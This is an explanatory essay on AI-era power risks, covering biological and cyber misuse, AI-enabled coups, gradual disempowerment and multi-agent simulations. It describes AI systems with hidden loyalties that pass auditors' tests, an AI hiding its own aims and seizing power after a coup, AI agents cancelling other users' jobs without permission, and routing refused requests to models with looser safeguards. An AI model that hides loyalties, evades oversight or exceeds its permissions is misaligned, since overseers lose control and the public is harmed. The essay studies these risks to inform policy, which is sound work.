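The British and American governments' AI testing institutes had examined an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K3, in July. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached between step 28 and 29. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, and the two best closed models did so six and seven times.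 Its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Nobody was defending the network, so the test is evidence of a danger to small, poorly protected organisations, not to a bank with a security team.

Moonshot's restraint is better than none, but it doesn't bind other developers. If ten companies could each publish an equally strong model with nothing removed, and each had an independent 10% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 65%. The least cautious company would then decide what everyone else could download. The delay may be short, since open models have trailed the best closed ones by less than a year.

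### Materials, skill and defenders

Critics reply that an attacker needs materials, skill and time as well as an AI's advice, and that defenders can use the same AI. These objections are stronger for some weapons than for others.

The objection that access to a model isn't enough to build a weapon is strongest for nuclear weapons. A model can explain the physics, but it can't supply enriched uranium, and as far as anyone knows, no group outside a government has ever had a nuclear weapon. Much the same is true of missiles, since better guidance software is useful mainly to people who already have missiles.

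For biological weapons, the need for skill and materials still protects us from most amateurs. Willingness has not been the main obstacle. The Effective Altruism Forum post *how to solve ai biosecurity* recounts that members of the Rajneeshee cult contaminated salad bars in ten Oregon restaurants with salmonella in 1984. Aum Shinrikyo had much bigger ambitions. The protection is weaker against trained scientists, who already have the skill and often a laboratory.

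The point about defenders is also weak in biology. Knowledge that helps make a pathogen more dangerous can also help make a vaccine, but defenders have to test the vaccine, manufacture it and get it to billions of people, while an attacker may need only one release. If AI does remove the need for skill, better medicine probably won't offset the added risk quickly.

Hacking is nearly the reverse. An attacker needs hardly any materials, and AI now supplies much of the skill and time. But defenders have an advantage, because a software company can use the same model to find and fix flaws in its own code before anyone attacks. Moonshot makes this argument for open weights, which could help organisations inspect old, neglected systems. The argument should work well for large technology companies, but it is less convincing for a hospital or small firm that takes months to install a fix, when an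 attacker can get in within hours.

Hacking is where small groups have clearly gained power, but the recorded damage is mostly stolen data, which falls far short of Bostrom's standard of devastation. An engineered disease could meet that standard, but there is still little evidence that AI would let a small group make one. People who take this view seriously today mostly worry about better future models, and about whether small groups will gain power in biology as they have in hacking.

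### Restricting access and making attacks harder

One response is to let fewer people use the dangerous abilities. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* (2026), a former US assistant secretary of defence calls for giving AI tools with this level of biological ability only to trusted researchers. Anthropic already restricts its newer models from answering many questions that could serve both medicine and weapons. Such limits slow some honest scientists, and they work only if every developer of a comparable model adopts them. In one of Anthropic's biological cases, when Claude refused requests, an intermediary sent them to other companies' models with looser safeguards.

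Governments can also guard the steps an attacker must take after getting advice from a model. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that others don't need their own machines, and that laboratories could check the backgrounds of people who do the riskiest work. In a policy framework from June, Anthropic (2026) asks governments to invest in making biological and cyber attacks harder to carry out. These measures seem like the better option because they work whichever model the attacker has used, even one that nobody can withdraw.

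If somebody invents a true black ball, a technology that anyone could use with materials found everywhere, Bostrom thinks only extremely effective policing could save civilisation. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, while AI monitors the recordings and alerts an officer to anything suspicious. He calculates that this would cost $140 per person per year, less than 1% of world output. He isn't recommending the system, and he acknowledges serious drawbacks that he doesn't try to weigh. For example, whoever ran it could use it against political opponents as easily as against terrorists.

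## The view that those in charge are the danger

Some people who worry about AI think those in charge, such as whoever ran Bostrom's surveillance system, are a greater danger than terrorists. Hardly anyone wants to kill billions of people, but plenty of people want more power, and some of them already run governments, armies and AI companies.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, makes the fullest case for this view. Forethought is a research organisation that studies how the world might change if AI overtakes people. In an AI-enabled coup, one person or a small group uses AI systems in place of human supporters to seize control of a state. The authors think that heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the best AI projects are most likely to attempt one, and that it could happen even in an established democracy. The 80,000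 Hours profile of power concentration often agrees with the paper, but Hadshar wrote that too, so the two are not independent evidence.

In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, an interview with the podcast's host, Daniel Filan, Davidson gave the United States about a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup, roughly the same as his figure for AI takeover. He reached the 10% by supposing that two of the necessary steps had a 40% chance each, which gives 16% instead. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a president and a company could each attempt a coup. He called the number "very made up", and it shows little more than that he takes the danger seriously.

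He also ranks this danger above that of terrorists with engineered diseases, though he said he hadn't compared the two in depth. Nearly everyone with power wants to keep dangerous models away from terrorists, whereas a president or chief executive may have access to the best models as part of the job. He thinks a dictatorship that relied on AI could last for a very long time.

### Why rulers have needed other people

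Even a dictator has to keep enough soldiers, officials and workers on side, because any of them can refuse to help.

Davidson distinguishes two kinds of coup. In a military coup, officers suddenly replace the government by force or the threat of it. In an executive coup, someone already in office removes the checks on their power, often over many years. His example is Venezuela, which was a fairly healthy democracy for decades in the 20th century but was considered authoritarian by most observers by 2020.

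A military coup can take very few soldiers. According to 80,000 Hours, 60 troops deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Davidson explains this with an argument from Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers don't want to fight one another, so each tries to end up on the winning side. Plotters who capture the radio station and announce victory may well win if nobody contradicts them, even if most of the army preferred the old government. Some plotters have gathered the generals, told them that everyone in the room had already agreed to the coup, and waited to see whether anybody objected.

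A coup hardly ever works in a mature democracy, because soldiers are loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to be loyal too. If robots replaced the soldiers, that protection would depend on the robots' training. AI systems could also replace officials who resigned in protest and workers who went on strike. A leader could even use them to replace the allies who had helped with the coup, and would no longer need to keep those allies happy.

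Today's AI could not do this. Forethought is describing systems that are better than the best human experts at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and hacking, along with robots that can do everything a soldier does.

### Five to fifty billion workers

Forethought calculates that by 2030 an AI project could have the equivalent of 5 to 50 billion workers. It assumes that the project could afford to run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system as capable as a person. Each copy would work all 8,760 hours of the year, about five times as many as a person with a full-time job:

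(1 to 10 billion copies) × 5 = 5 to 50 billion worker-equivalents

Even the lower figure is about 38,000 times the Manhattan Project's 130,000 people and more than 3,000 times the 1.5 million it takes to run Amazon.

The estimate assumes that AI will get as much thinking out of each arithmetic operation as the human brain does. If AI needs 1,000 times as many operations to do the same work, the range falls to between 5 million and 50 million. The estimate also depends on how many operations a brain performs, which nobody knows exactly. Elsewhere Forethought is more cautious and writes that companies could probably run "millions or billions" of copies.

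But the argument can hold even with a very large error. Five million tireless workers would still be 38 times the Manhattan Project's workforce. AI would have to be about 38,000 times less efficient than the brain for the low estimate to fall to 130,000, the size of that workforce.

These workers may be less useful than the same number of people. A billion copies of one system may all make the same mistake, and adding more copies does little to speed up a job that is waiting for an experiment to finish. Physical work also requires robots. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which mass production might cut to less than $1, but somebody would first have to build the factories. Forethought thinks a leader could do this in secret if no human workers were there to report it. Keeping it secret seems harder than that, since an arms factory needs land,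 electricity and deliveries, which people nearby might notice.

### Loyal staff, hidden loyalties and exclusive access

A leader could openly ask for loyal AI. Davidson imagines the United States hurrying to put robots into its army as tensions with China rise. The president argues that military machines have always followed orders without checking whether the orders were legal, so the robots should obey the commander-in-chief. Critics point out that this would let the president stage a coup, but the president has enough support to overrule them. The plan is obvious, so it doesn't require a brilliant AI strategist.

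Davidson thinks this might even be legal. The framers of the US Constitution clearly meant to limit the president's control of the army, but they wrote no rules for robots. The law is also a poor guide to what the robots should do in a real crisis, when a president and a court may disagree about which orders are lawful. A system trained to obey both the law and the president, but not told which comes first, might follow an illegal order.

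A company's chief executive has no such excuse for demanding the army's loyalty, and would have to hide it. Like a spy, an AI system with a hidden loyalty appears to serve its users but works for somebody else. Davidson thinks a minority of such systems might be enough. If a tenth of the army's machines were secretly loyal to one person and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis, that person could win in much the same way as the plotters at the radio station.

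Researchers have already produced models with hidden goals in experiments, but 80,000 Hours describes these as very basic and easy to detect. Tests for hidden loyalties will improve, but nobody knows whether they will improve fast enough to catch more sophisticated ones. Forethought worries most about a company whose AI is far more advanced than any its auditors have, or one that doesn't give auditors enough access to do their job. Even a company with a big lead would be taking a risk, because, as Davidson points out, somebody might run a better test on a stored copy five years later and discover the scheme.

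Exclusive access to the best AI would make either plan easier. If everyone had equally good systems, a leader's opponents could use theirs to notice a plot and resist it. Forethought expects access to narrow. Fewer companies may be able to afford the best models, and by April 2025 only Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had ever led the rankings on GPQA Diamond, a difficult science test. Inside each company, fewer people may be able to use the most dangerous abilities. This restriction is a sensible precaution against misuse, but a chief executive could demand an exception. Companies currently have to give their researchers access to their best models, but they would no longer need to if AI did the research.

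Davidson is much less sure that exclusive access would be enough without loyal systems in the army or government. A leader would probably use that access to get loyal systems in place, by asking the AI how to win the political argument or what weaknesses an opponent had. The leader could instead use the AI to design extraordinary new weapons and build them in secret, but Davidson admits this depends on "sci-fi-esque" claims about what superintelligent AI could do.

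### Wealth, information and speed

80,000 Hours describes three routes to extreme power concentration, by which it means a small number of people coming to make all the decisions that matter for everyone. One route is seizing an existing institution. A coup in one country would not be enough, because no government has that much power today, but a coup in the country with the best AI would be a big step towards it.

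The second route is economic. Democratic governments look after their citizens partly because healthy, educated people do more work and pay more tax. If AI did most of the work and a few companies paid most of the tax, politicians would have less reason to care what voters wanted and more reason to please the companies.

In an extreme case, one country or company could outgrow the rest of the world. Suppose it starts with half the world's output and grows at yearly rate g, while everyone else grows at rate h. After t years its output is ((1 + g)/(1 + h))ᵗ times everyone else's. If it grows by 30% a year and the others by 3%, it will have 99% of world output in about 20 years. If its output doubles every year instead, it will reach that share in about seven years.

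The growth rates are illustrative, and the plan has several weaknesses. The leader would need to start with about half the world's output, which no country has. It would also have to give up some of the benefits of trade and stop others from copying its technology for years. Its own companies and officials would have many chances to make money by going against the plan.

The third route is to interfere with what people know, so that they don't notice what is happening or can't organise against it. A company might keep its best systems secret, or use AI to lobby each member of a legislature individually. It might also sell AI advisers that subtly favour its interests, perhaps without anyone having planned the bias. 80,000 Hours describes an invented company, Apex, whose systems draft a government council's proposals, assess them and filter the news. By 2035 Apex's executives could seize control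 of the council, but they don't need to because it already does what they want. Researchers have studied this route less than the other two, and AI may turn out to be not much better than humans at manipulating people.

Experts whom 80,000 Hours consulted disagree about which route matters most. The routes are easy to combine, because money buys political influence and control of information makes both easier to get.

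An intelligence explosion, in which AI research speeds up enormously, would make all three worse. A company a few months ahead might become so much more capable than its rivals that they could neither find hidden loyalties in its AI systems nor defend themselves against its hacking. It could also sell those systems as replacements for workers. The world pays about $50 trillion a year for human labour, so even a short monopoly could be worth trillions.

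Speed would also make events harder for people to understand. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which lists takeover by a few humans among the main dangers of very fast progress, illustrates this by imagining the last hundred years squeezed into ten. The Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. His brother Robert later wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have chosen a different and much riskier course. Faster research would not make courts and elections run ten times as fast. Perhaps only people with the best AI advisers could keep up.

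### Grok's instructions and Anthropic's two models

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the chatbot's instructions. Davidson made a more serious accusation when he told AXRP that Musk was shamelessly altering Grok's instructions to promote political views he liked. Davidson didn't say which changes he meant or offer evidence that Musk had made them.

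If xAI's account is right, someone at an AI company got round its controls and changed what the chatbot told many people. If Davidson is right, the head of a company did something similar on purpose. Either would show that people inside AI companies are tempted to misuse AI in this way. But the incident is weak evidence that anyone could use AI to take over a country. The South African answers were so strange that users noticed them almost immediately, and rewriting a chatbot's instructions is far easier than giving it a loyalty that survives an expert's tests.

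Anthropic's strongest model is a better example of unequal access. Jacobs reports in *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* that in April 2026 the company gave an early version of Claude Mythos to about 150 organisations, which found more than 10,000 critical security flaws in their own systems. In June Anthropic released the next version as Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted users and as Claude Fable 5, with extra safeguards, to everyone else. Fable passes questions about sensitive topics in hacking, biology or chemistry to an older, weaker model.

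The arrangement was still in place in November, when Anthropic released version 5.2 of both, according to Quick Online Tips' *What Is Claude Mythos?* (2026). But on 30 November the company expanded the group of trusted Mythos users to include verified security teams in the American public sector, as it announced in *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026).

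Fable and Mythos behave the same in most kinds of work, so ordinary customers can use nearly all of the model's abilities. Anthropic is holding back the abilities that a lone hacker or a biologist with a grudge would want. It is hard to ask a company to keep dangerous tools from the public and then treat the restriction as a sign of tyranny. People should still worry a little that one private company decides who is trustworthy enough to use the restricted abilities, and that its own leaders presumably always qualify.

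A less publicised safeguard is closer to what Forethought fears. iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* reports that Fable 5 became less useful, without notice, when it detected someone trying to build a competing frontier AI system. The safeguard could prevent reckless people from copying a dangerous technology, and it could also protect Anthropic's lead. The public knows it exists, but a customer who got a poor answer could not tell whether the safeguard was the cause.

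### What could stop a would-be ruler

Power may stay spread out. Open-weight models are not far behind the best closed ones, and competition gives companies a strong reason to sell their best systems instead of keeping them to themselves. Voters, courts, journalists and rival billionaires would fight to keep the power they have. 80,000 Hours accepts that this could be enough, particularly if an intelligence explosion never happens or soon stalls. Forethought replies that a delay of a few months could become an enormous gap once AI speeds up AI research. So people often disagree about this because they disagree about how fast AI will improve, and those who expect steady progress have good reason to be less worried.

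Several companies with equally good AI could also check one another. Davidson mostly agrees, and thinks even two would provide much of the benefit. Each company's AI could inspect the other's for hidden loyalties. An army could let one company's system control a robot and give another company's the power to switch it off, so a plotter would have to corrupt both.

Competition between companies works much better as a check on a chief executive than on a president. A government that buys from five companies can still ask all five for systems that obey the president, and a company that refuses may lose the contract to one that doesn't. Competition therefore can't replace a legislature or a court that is willing to say no to the president.

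A company attempting a coup would also have trouble gaining control of the army. Davidson expects an army to use hundreds of AI systems for different equipment, rather than one model for everything. The company's AI would have to make sure that the company's leader could control enough of them, while military engineers, who already look out for Chinese spies, checked the designs. Davidson says this may turn out to be impossible. A coup by a president therefore looks like the more serious danger, at least in a country where the president can demand obedience openly.

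In the interview, Filan also objected that an AI system able to hide its loyalty to a chief executive from everyone else could hide its own aims from the chief executive. Filan added that a plotter who was 95% sure of the system's loyalty would still be taking a 5% chance of handing control of the world to it, and that people who run AI companies already have very comfortable lives.

Davidson answered that being able to deceive is different from wanting to. A company could have much better tests than outsiders, and a system it had prepared to pass the outsiders' tests might still fail the company's own. He also thinks people will be able to build hidden loyalties into AI systems before those systems can hide aims of their own without help, because a large research effort can achieve far more than a system working alone. And a company that has decided to sell a system widely has already accepted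 some risk that the system is misaligned.

But Davidson conceded that a company planning a coup would have to get its AI into the army faster than it otherwise would, and that the fear of misalignment might stop it. The fear won't stop everyone, though. As with the unilateralist's curse, the leader who goes ahead is likely to be the one who most underestimates the danger. If the AI is misaligned, the coup may still succeed, and the AI may then take power from the new ruler.

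For similar reasons, we shouldn't count on a dictator to protect humanity from misaligned AI. 80,000 Hours notes that a sole developer could be careful because it would have no competitors to race against. But the struggle to become the sole developer would encourage reckless decisions. Someone plotting to seize power would also have few people to supervise the AI, since most people would oppose the plot.

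The last objection is that a ruler who takes power by force still needs people to accept the new order. Davidson himself mentions a military government in Ghana that became so unpopular that it handed power back. The soldiers belonged to the same society as everyone else, and the country couldn't function without people's cooperation.

Davidson thinks powerful AI would weaken this check, because a ruler could replace people who refused to cooperate. He still expects a president with a robot army to want to look legitimate and to use as little force as possible. The president might ignore one court ruling, send robots to clear the protesters without shooting them, and then ignore another ruling. In time people would realise that nobody could stop the president.

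His reply is convincing if AI can run nearly the whole economy as well as the army. Until then, a ruler would still depend on millions of people who could refuse to work, and an early attempt to seize power would probably face the same resistance as a coup does now. Legitimacy may therefore protect people for some years after the first robot soldiers appear, but perhaps not for ever.

### Machines that refuse

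If those in charge are the danger, safeguards have to work against the people who would normally be responsible for them. Forethought proposes that governments divide control of military AI among many officers and buy it from several suppliers. It also proposes that AI companies let outside auditors look for hidden loyalties, keep records of how their leaders use the best models, and share those models with people who could raise the alarm. Davidson adds that companies could store a copy of each model where a plotter could not destroy it. The plotter would then have to worry that a test invented later might expose the plot.

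A determined leader could remove some of these safeguards. Forethought answers that many people who would take power if it were easy would not seek it out. That is plausible, so even imperfect rules could help. Leaders also have a selfish reason to support such rules, since none can be sure of ending up in charge.

But people who fear terrorists would advise against sharing the best models widely. Forethought proposes a compromise that varies by capability. It would publish most tools for planning and analysis, give hacking tools first to the people who defend important systems, and let several public bodies oversee weapons research without releasing the results. This seems reasonable, though a biologist with a grudge who works for one of the trusted organisations might still misuse that access.

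Forethought's most important proposal is to train AI systems to obey the law even when a leader tells them not to, so that machines could refuse illegal orders as soldiers can. Filan worried that this might work too well, because the American colonies broke the law when they left Britain, and he thinks it is probably good that people can sometimes do such things. Davidson said he had not thought enough about this and that Filan might be right. He suggested that AI could try to predict how reasonable judges would settle a dispute, or weigh everyone's interests in a real constitutional crisis. But a country that automates its army has to decide in advance what its robots would do. If California tried to secede, they would take whichever side their trainers had chosen years earlier.

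## The view that no small group need be at fault

Some people who worry about AI think the worst outcomes could come from millions of ordinary decisions by managers, engineers, officials and customers, who each do roughly what anyone else in their place would do. On this view, someone who looks for a culprit may well find one, but removing that person won't make much difference. Machines that refuse illegal orders would also be little help, because nobody would have ordered the harm.

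In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, the political scientists Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) noticed that writers on AI policy mostly divided the risks into accidents, in which a system behaves in ways nobody intended, and misuse, in which somebody uses it to do wrong. They thought this division draws attention to whoever or whatever took the last step before the harm. They added structure, meaning the incentives and circumstances that made that step likely.

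One of their examples is a self-driving Uber car that killed someone in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim in time to brake, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that braking too readily would make the car look bad next to competitors' cars, and they wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. More capable engineers might have helped, but they would have been under the same pressure.

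The crash was still an accident in the ordinary sense, and *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022) accepts that structural risks overlap with accidents and misuse. It is probably best to treat structure as another cause to look for rather than a separate kind of disaster.

A technology can also do harm when it works as intended and nobody misuses it. Some historians think European railways helped to cause the First World War, because their interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, though others disagree. Zwetsloot and Dafoe fear that AI could similarly help to cause a nuclear war. If it helped countries to find each other's hidden missiles and submarines, each might feel pressure to strike first in a crisis, even if all of them only wanted to defend themselves.

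One can test whether structure is to blame by imagining that a single person behaved differently and asking whether the danger would fall. Zwetsloot and Dafoe think that in many situations the danger would hardly change. They compare these situations to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set it off. Nobody can run this test on the real world, so people with different views of history will often disagree about the result.

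### Companies that can't afford to slow down

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch tells a story in which humanity dies out and no single person, company or AI system is the cause. It begins when several firms sell software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that use it make faster and better deals, so their competitors have to use it too. The most automated companies start to trade mainly with one another, and robots and software replace their remaining workers, who get very generous retirement packages.

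The companies sell people many cheap goods, so it is hard to persuade a court that they are doing harm. Regulators can't keep up with the companies' transactions. By the time everyone realises that the companies are no longer working for humanity, people depend on them too much to shut them down. The companies eventually use up things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

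Critch then changes the details so that, in one version, AI replaces the engineers before the managers. In another, banks automate themselves to keep up, and governments demand detailed reports, but some countries loosen their rules to attract the companies, and the stricter countries have to follow or fall behind. The ending stays the same because the pressure to produce more stays the same. He calls this a robust agent-agnostic process, which tends to reach the same result whoever carries out each step. A harmless example is a group of friends walking to a restaurant. If one of them wanders off, the rest keep going and the straggler catches up. It may be easier to persuade the whole group to eat somewhere else than to persuade one person not to come.

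But if each company's AI does what the shareholders want, it's not obvious why it would let them run out of air. Protecting people need not slow a company's growth much. Suppose one company grows by 30% a year, while a rival gives up a hundredth of its growth to protect them and grows by 29.7%. After 20 years the first company will have gained only about 5% on the second. But if the rival grows by just 15% because its AI has to wait for humans to approve its decisions, the first company will have gained nearly twelvefold. Based on these numbers, which are only illustrative, competition seems to threaten human control much more than human welfare.

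In Critch's story, a board might tell its AI chief executive to stop asking for approval, despite knowing the risk, because other boards had already done so. That would be a disaster only if the AI then did things the board would have rejected. The story therefore depends on some misalignment as well as competition, and it is much less likely if AI systems reliably do what their owners would want even when nobody is checking.

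Critch thinks giving each AI system a strong preference against human extinction would be valuable, but he also wants to reduce the pressure to compete and give companies better ways to cooperate. He admits nobody has worked out how much competition would be tolerable.

### When institutions no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make a broader argument that doesn't require any sudden jump in what AI can do:

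1. Economies, governments and cultures give people roughly what they want, though far from perfectly.
2. They do so partly because people steer them on purpose, for example by voting, and partly because they can't run without human work and thought.
3. As AI replaces that work and thought, people will lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where institutions already reward harmful behaviour, AI systems may be better than people at earning the rewards.
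5. Trouble in one institution will spread to the others, as when a rich industry lobbies a government.
6. People could end up unable to influence what happens to them, or even to get what they need to survive.

The second step is the most important. For over a century, about 60% of American economic output has gone to pay workers, and consumer spending now makes up around 70% of output. Companies have had to hire people and sell to them. If AI did most of the work, people would have less money, and companies would have less reason to make what people want.

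People who fear power concentration expect a few owners or rulers to gain the influence that everyone else loses. Kulveit and colleagues think the owners might lose influence too, because markets could become too fast and complicated for any human to follow.

The best evidence for this view comes from "rentier states", which get their income from oil or similar sources instead of taxing their citizens. Such governments can be less responsive to the public, and can use the money to keep the army and the elite loyal. But Norway was a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. This is some reason to hope that strong institutions can outlast the economic need for them, although Norway's government still depends on human officials, soldiers and workers, and a fully automated state would not.

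Taxing AI companies to give everyone an income would solve the economic problem only for as long as the government chose to keep paying. Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens would then depend on the state just as the state stopped depending on them. This objection doesn't justify leaving people without money, but it is a good reason to settle who controls the government before they need the payments.

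The argument about culture is more speculative. In the past, an idea that badly damaged the communities that believed it tended to die out with them. If AI systems can spread ideas among themselves, a harmful idea might survive without human believers. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. Sydney did little harm, but news stories about it ended up in the training data of later models, and a few lines of text could then make unrelated models behave like it.

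Critics doubt that people would let this happen. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this include every feedback loop that makes things worse and none that makes them better. In these scenarios, society heads for catastrophe without meaningful opposition, but people who lose their livelihoods don't usually respond that way. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance, but they expect companies and countries that resist to lose out to those that don't, and AI-equipped police to make protest less effective. As with AI-enabled coups, resistance is most likely to work while workers and soldiers can still refuse, so Jedlička's objection is strongest for the early years.

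People who hand decisions to AI may also be able to take them back. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) point out in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that people may keep the right to decide, alternatives they could switch to, and institutions able to change the arrangement. The argument for permanent disempowerment therefore needs a point of no return. Kulveit and colleagues leave finding such thresholds to future research, so they have described a plausible danger without showing when, or whether, it would become irreversible.

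They believe people can still intervene, but say nobody has a "concrete plausible plan" for preventing the outcome. They suggest measuring AI's share of the economy, taxing AI revenue, requiring human oversight of critical decisions and giving people AI delegates to argue for their interests. They expect direct limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because a country that adopts them alone may fall behind.

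### One agent each, or one for everybody

Researchers can study AI agents in small simulated worlds, though they can't experiment on a whole economy. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios in which several users needed the same scarce resource. It compared a single agent that served everyone with a team in which each user had their own agent. The teams did worse in all four settings.

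In one setting, between 4 and 16 researchers shared an overnight budget for AI jobs that was too small for all of them. When one copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 managed the budget for everyone, it achieved 64% of the best possible result, compared with 30% for separate copies that could message each other. Many agents in the bigger groups did nothing. With a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 5, the share of agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of 16.

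In another setting, agents at a fully booked clinic had to fit in urgent patients and reschedule the people they displaced. Opus 5 succeeded 84% of the time as a single agent and 71% of the time as a team. Opus 5 agents that couldn't message each other did better than those that could. In a third setting, a group ordered food or booked a trip together, and the single agent honoured one user's special request about twice as often as the team did. Someone had nearly always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but that agent often went ahead before the message arrived. The gap was smallest among programmers who had to get their fixes into a shared project before a deadline, where Opus 5 scored 92% as a single agent and 81% as a team.

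These results show that agents which are good at their own tasks can still do badly as a group. They are much weaker evidence for Critch's story, because most of the failures look like poor coordination rather than ruthless competition. Some of the agents were also partly to blame, since the GPT and Qwen models cancelled or cut back other users' jobs without permission about four to seven times per run.

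A simulated traffic jam is closer to a harm that is no one's fault. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 GPT agents chose between two roads. When the researchers added a sentence warning that others might follow a tip recommending one road, most of the agents crowded onto the other. The average journey rose from 64 to 95 minutes, although any agent on the crowded road could have saved 69 minutes by switching. The agents had no bad aims, but because they were similar, they drew the same conclusion from the warning.

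Simulations like these can show that an outcome is possible, and researchers can find what causes it by changing one detail at a time. But they don't measure how often it would happen in the real world, where patients complain, companies sue and people learn from last week's traffic. Paliskara and colleagues also designed their scenarios to create conflicts over resources, so we can infer little about ordinary life from the size of the gap.

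Their most useful finding may be how easily they could fix the problem. Giving every agent in the clinic three extra instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 71% to 95%, well above the single agent's 84%. Changing the rules rather than the agents is the kind of remedy Zwetsloot and Dafoe recommend. But researchers can impose any rule they like in a simulation, and Paliskara and colleagues warn that real groups of agents may form without anyone in a position to do that.

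### A calmer version

An economy run by one AI system might coordinate very well, but whoever controlled the system would have enormous power. Computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think people are too ready to accept such central control in the name of safety. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they agree that the companies that build AI don't decide what it does to the world. But they think the many institutions that have to adopt AI will slow it down, whereas Critch and Kulveit expect competition to push those institutions to adopt it faster.

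Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a new method, building products with it, and the slow process of learning to use those products. Factories got little benefit from electricity until nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. Concerns about safety slow adoption further. One company's AI tool for detecting sepsis did well in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for at most 3.5% of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI will transform the economy over decades and that people will stay in control of it.

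Programming has not followed this pattern well. The essay said that AI's effect on real software engineering appeared modest. Less than two years later, Paliskara and colleagues cited a projection that a single tool, Claude Code, will write over 20% of the public contributions on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, by the end of 2026. Software may be unusual, since programmers adopt tools quickly and can test the results easily. Hospitals and courts may well take much longer to adopt AI.

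Slow adoption doesn't refute Kulveit and colleagues, because the process they describe is gradual. But it does give voters and legislators more time to notice what is happening while they still have the power to respond. Narayanan and Kapoor are more confident than Kulveit and colleagues that people will use that time.

Kapoor and Narayanan explain their warning about central control in a later essay for the same institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* They argue that governments would have to license new models and restrict open-weight ones to keep dangerous abilities out of circulation. Governments would probably need more power each time the technology improved, and might end up with permanent authority over what people can research and publish. The system would also depend on a single barrier, so one discovery that made models cheaper to train could defeat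 it.

They would rather spread defences widely, by testing the computers of schools, hospitals and power grids for weaknesses and screening orders for synthetic DNA. They concede that attackers don't have to wait for society to adopt AI, and that the American government is bad at the patient work their plan requires. Their approach is also easier to apply to attacks than to a slow loss of influence, which has no attacker and no obvious time to respond. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* acknowledges that the original essay should have been clearer about using resilience against such diffuse risks.

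### People who can change the rules

Structures consist of people, so perhaps a few people in the right positions could still change them. The experiments offer some support for this. Whoever wrote the warning about the road had more influence over the traffic than any of the 50 drivers. In *Social Priors* (2026), five AI agents fish from a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Whatever they leave doubles by the next month, up to that limit. If each agent takes 10 tons from a full lake, the stock recovers completely, but if each takes 20, no fish are left. Replacing one of the five with a more cooperative or more selfish agent changed how the whole group fared.

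Each agent at the lake is one of five, a much larger share than any company has of the world economy. The lake is more like the AI industry, which has perhaps five or six leading companies, except that no new agents can join the group at the lake.

It also matters what these people can change. An Uber engineer who insisted on keeping the emergency brake might have made the car look worse than competitors' cars. A regulator who required the brake in every company's cars would have removed that disadvantage. After automated trading contributed to a sudden stock market crash in 2010, new rules paused trading for everyone when prices moved too fast. Under the Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. Relatively few officials negotiated these rules, so a small group can change a structure if it has the authority to bind all the competitors.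 Where no one has that authority, as between rival countries, the group has to persuade the others to accept the rule.

This view does not excuse people who help keep a bad structure in place. Kulveit and colleagues note that AI companies have an incentive to oppose some regulation to protect future profits, and that tobacco companies spent decades influencing governments and public opinion. An executive who says competition leaves no choice, while paying lobbyists to fight rules that would bind every competitor, deserves some of the blame.

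## Who could stop a leading project today

The owners of a leading project's chips could cut off its compute. Its founders or directors could order it to stop, its staff could refuse to work, and a government could ban it. As far as outsiders know, nobody has yet made a leading company stop training its next model. But people in most of these positions have used some of their power since 2023, and the results suggest how much power they have.

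### The owners of the chips

Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, told a summit in Geneva on 19 November 2026 that "a handful of men" still control much of the world's AI computing power. According to The Straits Times' *AI being run in a ‘mediaeval’ way*, he said five technology companies own more than 70% of it, which he saw as a glaring democratic deficit.

His figure matches an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch compares different chips by their peak speed relative to the H100, a common Nvidia chip, and expresses the total as a number of H100s.

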